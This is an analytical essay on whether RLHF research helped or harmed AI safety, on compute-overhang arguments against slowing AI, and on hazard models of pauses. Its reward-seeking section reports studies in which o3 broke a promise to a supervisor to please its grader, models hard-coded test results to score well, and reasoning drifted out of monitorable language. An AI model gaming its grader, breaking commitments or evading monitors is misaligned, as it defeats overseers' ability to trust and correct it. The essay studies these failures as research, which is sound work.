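Reinforcement learning matters far more to AI now than it did in 2023. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute used for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, fell from 67% to 7%. The share for reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the most recent quarters are projections, but the shift is too large for that to matter much.

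Most of this is not RLHF. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on the model's code. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) credits this method with most of the recent progress in reasoning. One early example Lambert describes is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way in January 2025 from a model that had had no supervised fine-tuning.

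So the largest gains in capability came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no human ratings. RLHF may still have led to it sooner, because the teams that built RLHF also built much of the first infrastructure for running reinforcement learning on large language models. But verifiable rewards are an obvious idea for anyone who works on reinforcement learning and has a capable language model. No one seems to have estimated how much later the method would have come without RLHF. The delay could be anywhere from zero to a year or more, and a year would far exceed every figure in the 2023 argument.

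#### Alignment by late 2026

Alignment researchers also use reinforcement learning, much as Christiano had hoped. OpenAI took a realistic training mixture, mostly ordinary reinforcement learning data, and added a small proportion designed to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The new model did better on more than 80% of over 50 tests of alignment and good behaviour than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without the addition. Many of those tests were quite unlike the training data. Lambert also notes that developers now use language models as graders wherever a program can't check the answer. These graders do the same job as the reward model in RLHF.

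In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The research of 2017 to 2020 doesn't deserve all the credit for how well aligned current models are. But nearly every large developer now uses some form of training on judgments of good and bad answers to shape its models' behavior, roughly as Christiano predicted.

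#### Reward-seeking

The same kind of training can also teach a model to seek a high score. Such a reward-seeking model predicts what its grader will reward and does that, even when its users or developers want something else. The problem is hard to see because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

To detect reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents had to set the grader against another party because a model that read only about the grader might have inferred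 that its users wanted the same thing, and followed the grader's preference to please them.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turns out to be impossible without it. The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
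|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader on harmless matters of style. Its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more obedient in general. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that another group had deliberately trained to cheat on tests, and the effect rose from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account, reports a much smaller change in a second such model, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

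These results are good evidence about o3 but weaker evidence about models in general. All the tests involve coding or similar tasks, and OpenAI doesn't release the versions without safety training to the public. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This may be because Olmo 3 had far less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has shown this. The problem also appears outside this experiment. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely do things like writing the expected test results directly into their code to score well.

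Some recent theory helps to explain why such a trait might appear late. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a behaviour spreads under a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In each batch of training, the behaviour's log-weight (the logarithm of its relative weight among the model's possible behaviours) grows by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those outputs score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. A rare behaviour gets little reinforcement because it seldom occurs. Its share grows in proportion to π²(1 − π), so if its advantage stays the same, going from 1% to 2% of outputs takes about nine times as many batches as going from 10% to 20%. This is Pierson's earthquake on a small scale. For most of the training run there would be little to see.

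The behaviour doesn't have to earn the reward itself to become more common. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows traits spreading merely because they tend to accompany good answers. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, since guessing what the grader will reward works in every environment while narrower habits work only in some. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually show which parts of training cause reward-seeking, and so how much of it is due to methods that came from RLHF.

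The connection is loose at present, because the o3 run used automatic graders rather than a reward model built from human ratings, and any laboratory that had arrived at verifiable rewards by another route would probably have had the same problem. Koller describes a related harm that is just as loosely connected. He proves that training with verifiable rewards, unlike supervised fine-tuning, allows a model's written reasoning to drift without limit from normal language, which makes it harder for people to monitor.

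The reward-seeking studies also count partly as a benefit of research on human feedback. In 2023 Christiano argued that RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic examples of models gaming their overseers, so that researchers could study them before they became dangerous. Højmark and colleagues studied such an example.

### The paths together

| Path from RLHF research | Delay after 2017 | Sign | Evidence |
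|---|---|---|---|
| A base for later alignment methods | 2 to 9 years | Good | Good that later methods use reinforcement learning, weak on how much later they would otherwise have come |
| ChatGPT's popularity, investment and competition | 5 to 6 years | Bad | Strong that it happened, weak on RLHF's share |
| Public and government attention | From 5 years | Unclear | Weak |
| Reinforcement learning as a main source of capability | 7 to 9 years | Bad | Strong that it happened, weak on the link to RLHF |
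| Reward-seeking models | About 8 years | Bad | Good for o3, mixed for other models, weak on the link to RLHF |
| Reasoning that is harder to monitor | About 8 years | Bad | Moderate, and weak on the link to RLHF |
| Realistic failures to study | About 9 years | Good | Moderate |

The bad paths outnumber the good ones, but counting rows doesn't show whether the overall effect was bad, because one large effect can outweigh several small ones. The evidence is strongest on whether things happened and weakest on whether RLHF research caused them. Judging causation better would take better evidence about what other laboratories would have done without RLHF, and when, rather than more years of data about ChatGPT or o3.

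The cumulative effect could really have changed from positive to negative between 2019 and early 2023. It was probably slightly positive at the end of 2019, since the research had produced a working method and had hardly sped anything up. ChatGPT then caused the main harm all at once. That harm was enough to make the total negative if Habryka's figures are about right, but the total may never have turned negative if Christiano's are right.

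Between early 2023 and late 2026, the known benefits and harms both grew as new effects appeared and people learned about existing ones. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, for example, so its tendency to side with the grader was probably in place more than a year before Højmark and colleagues published their measurements. A judge writing in the summer of 2025 would have missed it. The evidence has changed a great deal since 2023, mainly by increasing the possible size of both benefits and harms, but it doesn't show that the net effect changed sign again. Whether the net effect was positive or negative at the end of 2026 is still unknown.

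## Testing the claim that slowing down now causes a faster jump later

Christiano's defence of RLHF included the claim that holding it back would only lead to a faster jump later. People make the same argument against pauses, limits on training and most other ways of slowing AI down. If they are right, restraint looks good while it lasts, because models are weaker than they would have been, and then does harm when developers make up the lost ground all at once. Someone judging the policy after two years would see only the benefit. But anyone can claim that a policy that seems to be working will backfire later, so we have to ask what developers could do on the day the restraint ended.

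### From Bostrom to Altman

The idea became widely known through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A short article he wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), calls it computing overhang. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for human-level AI proves extremely hard to write, there will be a huge amount of cheap computing power to run it on by the time somebody writes it. Copies could spread across that hardware until AIs outnumbered people, with some thinking thousands of times faster.

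The overhang in this story exists because the software is late, not because anyone holds anything back, and it concerns running AI rather than training it. AI still had this kind of room, at least in hardware, although a participant in an online reading group on the book, in *Superintelligence 6*, thought it had probably been used up already. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), from the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. By mid-2026 this slack had turned into a shortage, and rents for four-year-old AI chips were rising. So AI has already had one large overhang, which built up without any pause and took about three and a half years to run down.

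Overhang became an argument for speed in February 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late, and by whether the takeoff (the rise from the first AGI to much more powerful systems) is fast or slow. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and take off slowly. Short timelines seemed to him to make coordination easier and to be more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn how to make AI safe and to adapt.

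The claim seems to assume that because compute gets cheaper every year, an AGI that arrives late will have much more of it to expand into. But an early AGI may also have plenty of room to expand, because developers won't yet have bought all the compute they could afford. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If AGI had arrived at the end of 2023, OpenAI could presumably have expanded its compute at least as fast.

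A year after Altman's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely thought this was hard to reconcile with worrying about overhang. Lovely predicted that Altman wouldn't get $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy of the article, Lovely added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion of compute deals in 2025.

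The criticism is largely right. If the reason for hurrying is to reach AGI before compute is abundant, making compute abundant defeats the purpose. Altman could reply that new chips add no unused compute if developers put them to work as they arrive, and in 2026 they do. But the overhang in Bostrom's original sense still grows, because chips that serve customers today could later run copies of a more capable AI. None of this shows whether the argument itself is sound, only that Altman may have changed his mind or never have given overhang much weight.

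The word "overhang" also has other meanings. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026) writes about a "capability overhang", usually understood as the gap between what models can already do and what people do with them. He thinks slowing model progress would shrink this gap, whereas Altman's argument predicts that a slowdown would increase the compute overhang. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a pause "reduces the overhang" and both be correct. For judging a restraint, the relevant meaning is the room to raise AI capability quickly with compute that already exists or can soon be obtained.

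### What has to be true

As a case against restraint, the overhang argument needs four premises:

1. The restraint leaves capacity unused.
2. The restraint ends suddenly, or developers find a way round it.
3. Developers can then catch up with where they would have been.
4. Abrupt progress is more dangerous than the same progress made earlier and more gradually.

The research group AI Impacts discusses most of these in *Cruxes for overhang*. It lists several ways a ceiling on training compute could end suddenly. The law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it because a rival country seemed to be pulling ahead. These are plausible but far from certain. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives examples of valuable technologies that people have held back for a long time. For instance, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines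 from the 1970s to the 2000s.

A government can also avoid a sudden end by raising the ceiling in steps. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) similarly distinguishes halting AI from "pacing", which means adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle. He thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, but he is more open to pacing.

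How far developers could catch up is harder to estimate. AI Impacts describes two extremes. In one, a pause doesn't change what is possible at each date, and developers reach that level as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, they resume at their old rate, so a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind where they would have been. One way to choose between these is to ask how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, progress depends mainly on compute and catching up is easy. If it would have been much worse, most of the progress came from what people learned in between, and a pause would delay that learning too.

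After a pause, AI development would probably catch up only part of the way to where it would have been without one. AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size the year before, and a paused company misses that smaller run. It also misses the revenue, investment, researchers and data that better models bring in, which help to build the next ones.

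History offers little support for a strong rebound. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that stopped for some outside reason and then quickly returned to its earlier path. The closest match was land speed records, but their recovery was partial and didn't last. A reader later suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, after which the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. But the country was by then at war and would have built many ships anyway. The person who ran the search looked into the case, found the tonnage data unreliable, and still concluded that overhang is uncommon.

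The best reply seems to come from a reader of AI Impacts' blog, who argued that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when the research stops. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. If so, the historical record is a poor guide to whether capacity builds up during a pause, though it is still some evidence about how often people manage to use such capacity all at once.

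Even if developers catch up completely after a cap on training ends, dangerous AI doesn't arrive sooner than it would have without the cap. Suppose it would arrive in year four without a cap. If a cap holds for three years and developers then catch up within a year, it still arrives in year four. If it had been due in year two, the cap would delay it by at least a year. The harm of an abrupt rise is that people spend three years with today's models and then rush through the intermediate ones, from which they might have learned more. That harm will seem serious to a judge who thinks people learn mainly from systems close to the dangerous ones, but perhaps minor to one who thinks safety research and new laws can make good use of three years with today's models.

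### Chips, algorithms, money and surprise

Several different things can pile up during a restraint, and they don't behave alike.

Unused chips accumulate only if companies keep making them. In 2026 they probably would, because demand for compute exceeds supply. Once the chips are in a data centre, a company can quickly switch them between jobs. By May 2026, for example, Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that the five best-equipped developers together were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could rent much more.

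Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that algorithmic research would be much harder for governments to monitor than compute, so any compute outside their control would become more and more effective. Developers could also apply a known method in their next training run without building anything first. But if the law limits only compute, they will use new methods within that limit as soon as they find them, and few will be left unused to cause a jump later. Unused methods pile up mainly when a rule forbids more capable models, however they are made. Some methods help only in very large training runs, and a pause may prevent researchers from finding them.

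Investors who can't fund larger models during a slowdown may put their money into something else. If the money is still available when the restraint ends, a company can commit it quickly but then has to wait for the hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. The unspent money could therefore speed up growth in compute after the restraint ends, but it is unlikely to produce an overnight jump.

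Public surprise is a gap between what AI can do and what people expect of it. The gap grows when developers keep training models but stop releasing them. It can close in a week, as Christiano says it did after ChatGPT came out, and the sudden attention can bring in a lot of money. A pause on training doesn't create this gap, because there are no hidden models to surprise people. Even during a pause on release, developers can keep the gap small by describing what their models can do, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos.

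### A three-year cap

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown fourfold a year, but a government holds it constant for three years. The largest permitted run would then be 1/64 the size it would otherwise have been (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). How much of this gap a company can close at once depends on what happened to its chips during those three years.

A company might have 100 units of compute when the cap begins and use 10 of them for its largest training run. This is roughly realistic, because final training runs use a small part of developers' compute. To return to its old path after three years, the company would need 640 units for a run of the same length.

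| The company's compute during the cap | After three years | Share needed to close the 64-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year, to serve customers | 2,700 units | 24% |
| Doubles every year | 800 units | 80% |
| Doesn't grow | 100 units | Impossible, since using everything gives a 10-fold increase |

If the chips already exist and serve customers, the company can close the whole gap by switching about a quarter of them to training. It would lose revenue and would need enough of the chips in places where they could work together, but it wouldn't have to wait for construction. The new model would be ready after some months of training.

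If nobody built the chips, the company can make its training run at most ten times larger, and only by shutting down everything else. That still leaves it short by a factor of 6.4. The company could have made the same tenfold increase the day before the cap began, so the cap didn't cause it. To close the rest of the gap, the company would need new data centres, which take about two years to build. In that time, the path without a cap would have risen another 16-fold if growth had continued.

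So a limit on training that leaves chip production alone can create a large overhang, and a limit on the chips themselves creates almost none. AI Impacts says the same of measures that raise the price of compute or slow the spread of ideas. (Controls on selling chips to China restrict one country's supply and raise other questions.)

Fourfold growth is a little below the recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Three years at those rates would leave a 64-fold to 216-fold gap, with a central estimate of 125-fold. But growth can't stay that fast for long without an enormous change in the economy. The world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Training runs have grown faster than this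 partly because the leading developers took a larger share of the world's chips and partly because they trained for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Extending runs beyond about nine months probably won't be worthwhile, and on the current trend they will reach that length around 2027.

If growth in training compute would have slowed to 2.5-fold a year without a cap, a three-year cap would leave a gap of about 16-fold, rather than the 64-fold gap implied by fourfold annual growth. A critic who calculates the gap from the growth rates of the early 2020s would then overstate the overhang from a cap that starts in 2027.

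The size of the later jump also depends on whether the limit is a fixed amount of compute or a share of the company's total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift compute from research on new capabilities to customers and safety work, starting in January 2027. It estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In its example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research. When the limit ends, the company could return to that share within days, raising its research compute about 4.3-fold. The increase would be the same whether the limit lasted one year or three, because 15% of a growing total also grows. Under a fixed ceiling, the possible jump would get larger every year as the company's total compute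 grew.

### What slower compute growth does to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to convert a 64-fold gap in compute into a gap in what models can do, which is not also 64-fold. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when an AI can complete it half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this time horizon doubled about every seven months.

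Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and *A* measures how much more effective algorithms have made each unit of training compute. The exponent β accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find, and λ sets how much more progress extra experiments bring. Given that compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies that the time horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves the time horizon's growth.

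Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. The delays also grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, for which there is weak evidence. In that case, AI that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

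The most important assumption is in the second equation, where algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. This rules out AI researchers speeding up their own field on a fixed stock of chips, which Kokotajlo expects and Erdil doubts. Whitfill and colleagues found that halving compute growth would still cut progress by about 45% if human researchers mattered too. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and the supply of AI researchers could grow much faster. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that something besides the old compute trend is now contributing to progress. Planning around 2033 would be a mistake, though slower compute growth probably does mean slower progress.

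The model also helps estimate the jump after the three-year cap. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from two families of open models that, with the same algorithms, the time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.454. A 64-fold increase in compute would therefore multiply the time horizon by about 6.6, which is about 19 months of progress at the old pace. Three years of uninterrupted progress would have multiplied it by about 35, with better algorithms accounting for the difference. If the cap covered only the size of training runs, algorithms would have kept improving during it, and the jump at the end would be worth those 19 months. If it also covered experiments, algorithms would have fallen behind too, and the company couldn't recover that lost progress simply by moving chips.

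A jump of 19 months in one release would be large, but it is smaller than the figure of 64 suggests. The estimate is based on only two families of models, and the newest models are trained with far more reinforcement learning, so the true figure could be quite different.

### What time is worth later

In early 2023, Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the end point forward by only half a year. This is because investment, chip production, training new researchers and building products all take time, and better AI speeds them up by less than a year. The world would lose a year of early time and get half a year back later. The loss and gain would cancel out if later years are twice as useful for safety as present ones.

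More generally, if a one-year push brings the end forward by *f* years, the push breaks even when a later year is worth 1 / (1 − *f*) present years. This is 2 for *f* = 0.5 and 5 for *f* = 0.8. The same calculation applies in reverse to a slowdown. With *f* = 0.5, slowing AI by a year now would delay the end by half a year and shorten the later period by half a year.

Christiano believed that later time was worth a lot more. He thought most of the safety community's work was worth at most a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe, though he accepted that the average difference was smaller. AI Impacts gives reasons for this, including that later researchers will have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous AI looks like. Even so, Christiano guessed that faster progress had gone from net positive to net negative around GPT-3, and that by 2023 it was probably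 harmful, though less so than people who ignored the half-year would think. This isn't a delayed sign reversal, because he was comparing speedups made at different dates. He thought he might well revise the judgment in hindsight.

There are two objections to the estimate. First, a researcher's preliminary, unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies found that an unusually large advance didn't seem to slow later progress. If that holds for AI, *f* is close to 1 and almost none of the time lost to a push is recovered later. Second, later time may be less valuable. Companies will have more money at stake, governments may be racing one another, and the systems in use will be more dangerous, so each extra month carries more risk. People who learn how powerful AI is becoming may also respond by building it faster. Mathematical models of pauses weigh these risks against the gains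 from safety work.

The estimate has also aged, whether or not it was right at the time. Christiano was trading time in 2023 for time just before advanced AI arrives. If it arrives as early as Lifland and colleagues think it may, 2027 falls in that more valuable late period, and the reasoning that excused speeding up in 2023 is a reason to slow down. On Erdil's longer forecast, it may still be possible to trade earlier time for later time.

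### Objections to hurrying

In 2022, Grace went through the arguments for going faster, including that it makes progress smoother, that it saves the ability to slow down for later, and that a push now forces slower progress afterwards. She found them all plausible but thought nearly all could go either way. She put more trust in the ordinary benefits of time. In an extra year, researchers get more done, relations between countries may improve, and the public can change its mind quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020. When a clever argument conflicts with a simple one and nobody has examined the clever one carefully, she would follow the simple one, which in this case is the argument for slowing down dangerous technology.

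That is a sensible default for slowing down in general, but it helps less with a particular law, since a ceiling that expires on a fixed date while companies keep buying chips isn't a simple case of slowing down. Even people who take slowing down seriously worry about overhangs. Carlsmith counts them among the ways restraint could do more harm than good, though he worries more about concentrating power and losing ground to authoritarian governments. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing also includes them among the ways a pause could backfire.

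Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, reject the whole case for racing ahead. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that progress wouldn't stay gradual even if every available chip were in use. An AI that needed a large part of the world's compute might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. They think there should be a lot of room to improve efficiency, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb.

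This is a good answer to Altman, who wanted short timelines because he expected a slower takeoff, but it doesn't show that extra compute is harmless. If capability takes off at some threshold regardless, more chips at that moment still mean more copies of the AI.

Their point about training is harder to answer. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so when training finishes, the same hardware can run many copies. A reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run, which would allow some 1,250 copies on the training hardware. The same reader estimated that a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the imbalance grows with model size. Racing to ever larger training runs would therefore enlarge this overhang. Racing may also leave more algorithms undiscovered.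 A developer who reaches dangerous AI early by spending heavily will use cruder methods than one who gets there later, and the new AI can then quickly find the better ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call the argument practically a non sequitur, because nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building more AIs sooner doesn't solve that. This goes a little too far, because access to stronger models does help some research. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and the experiments that caught o3 siding with its grader needed a model like o3. The remaining question is whether this access helps enough to make up for having less time, which doesn't depend on overhang.

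### A test for overhang claims

Anyone who says that a restraint will cause a jump should be able to answer these questions, with numbers or dates where possible:

1. What will be unused on the day the restraint ends, who will hold it, and how much of it would have been there anyway?
2. What would end the restraint, and would it end in a day or in steps?
3. How much more capable could models become within a year of that day, using only chips that already exist or are nearly finished?
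4. How long would people have with models just short of the dangerous level, with the restraint and without it?
5. What would they do with the time the restraint gives them, and could they do it with weaker models?

The critic's claim fails at the first question when applied to a freeze on building data centres, because a freeze leaves hardly any chips waiting to be used. Larsen and Dean's limit fits the claim better, since companies would still hold the chips and could return to full-speed research within days. But research compute would increase about fourfold rather than 64-fold, and regulators could spread out the increase by raising the limit from 15% in steps. The critic would then have to show that this gradual return is still worse than never having slowed down.

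## Working out whether a pause lowers risk, and by what date

A pause can do harm even if no jump follows it, because existing models stay dangerous while everyone waits. It can also do good if people use the time to make later models safer. With rough numbers for both effects, a judge can work out whether a pause lowers total risk and when the answer will be clear.

### State hazard and step hazard

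*State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it grows with the time spent at that level. For example, a model could escape its developer's control on any day it exists, so the risk adds up over time. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with the capability gained. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain. A climber faces cold and thin air every day at high altitude, while the danger of a fall depends on the distance climbed.

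Slowing down adds state hazard, because people spend longer at each level, but doesn't change step hazard. A pause stops step hazard only while it lasts, because the steps still lie ahead.

Suppose that at full speed the hazard of catastrophe is 0.5% a month for 12 months, 5% a month for the next 6, and then zero because people have the technology under control. The cumulative hazard *H* is 12 × 0.005 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.36, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 30%.

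Now suppose the developers pause for 12 months first. During the pause, only the existing models' state hazard remains, at 0.2% a month.

| Month | Full speed | Pause, nothing learned | Pause that halves all later hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 18 | 0.360 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| 24 | 0.360 | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| 30 | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.204 |

If nobody learns anything, the pause looks better at every date until about month 29.5 and worse after that. The crossover comes so late because most of the hazard falls in the last six months of development. After two years, cumulative hazard is 0.084 with the pause and 0.36 without it, so anyone reviewing the pause then would judge it a great success. If the pause halves all later hazard, its total is 0.204 and it remains the better option. To break even, the developers have to learn enough to cut later hazard by 0.024 / 0.36,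 or about 7%.

Survival would again be weak evidence, since the chance of reaching month 30 without a catastrophe is 70% at full speed and 68% with the useless pause. Judging a pause therefore requires estimates of the hazards and of what people learned.

The effect of extra time also depends on when it is added. Before the pause ends, state hazard is 0.2% a month, which leaves 0.3% for step hazard in the first stage of development. If the 5% monthly hazard in the second stage divides in the same proportion, 2% of it is state hazard. A 12-month pause halfway through that stage would then add 0.24, more than the 0.15 of hazard still to come, while the same pause at the start of development would add only 0.024. Going at half speed throughout would raise the total to 0.504.

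### When a month of pause pays

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a fuller version of this calculation. A laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Its compute doubles every six months, whatever it does. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outdoes the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against all later models as well as the current one. The hazard per month is

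λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard at a given capability and *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, both before accounting for safety knowledge. The speed of progress is d*F*/d*t*. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

To value a short pause at date *t*, Gan first assumes that the laboratory afterwards goes on exactly as it would have, only later. The pause then lowers total risk if

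*mA*(*t*) > *w*(*t*)

- *A*(*t*) is the cumulative hazard still ahead at date *t* if the laboratory doesn't pause.
- *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month of pause. When it is small, it is roughly the fraction by which that month lowers all later hazard.
- *w*(*t*) is the hazard per month of standing still, meaning the state hazard of the current model after allowing for the safety knowledge so far.

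The left side is the future hazard that a month's learning removes, and the right side is the hazard that a month's waiting adds.

Gan takes most of the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, getting from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan splits this hazard equally between state hazard and step hazard, and puts three quarters of it in roughly the last three months. At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.00235, so a month of pause removes 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117, of cumulative hazard. As development goes on, less hazard lies ahead and the current model gets more dangerous, so the value of a month's pause turns negative at month 15.9. This happens at month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its capability research compute to safety work during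 the pause, and at month 14.8 if it gives all its research compute to customers.

These inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the 18 months and the 75% only as an example and says its writers are highly uncertain. Their guess is that a good system of risk assessment could cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and sets *m* so that the result is 40%. The model therefore isn't evidence that an early pause would cut risk by nearly half, because Gan assumed that reduction when setting *m*. It is more useful for showing how the benefit changes with the starting date.

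The 75% estimate has less effect on whether the value is positive or negative. Gan cites much lower estimates, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Scaling every hazard down by the same factor shrinks *A* and *w* together, so if *m* stays the same, the value still turns negative at month 15.9.

A later pause can be better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if early findings don't carry over to later models. Gan modelled a 12-month pause with research compute moved to safety. In the basic scenario, the pause works best at the very start, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of all knowledge goes out of date along the way, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then only lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%.

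### A pause in which nobody learns anything

If *m* is zero, the rule implies that every pause raises risk. Gan found that this is wrong when compute keeps growing. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, even with no learning.

The laboratory has four times as much compute when it resumes. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the laboratory resumes at twice its old speed and is still about 35% faster at the end. It reaches the final level only 5.2 months late, which is close to Christiano's guess that a year's slowdown would delay the end by half a year. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The faster research afterwards cuts the hazard by 0.201, because the laboratory spends less time with the more dangerous models at later levels. If the laboratory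 starts the pause later, it holds a more dangerous model while it waits, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises risk.

This is the catching up that worries people concerned about overhang. Here it makes the pause safer, because Gan assumes that step hazard depends on how far capability moves, not on how fast.

Suppose instead that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to the power *p*. Crossing a stretch of capability at speed *v* takes a time proportional to 1/*v*, so the total step hazard for that stretch is proportional to

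*v*^*p* × 1/*v* = *v*^(*p* − 1)

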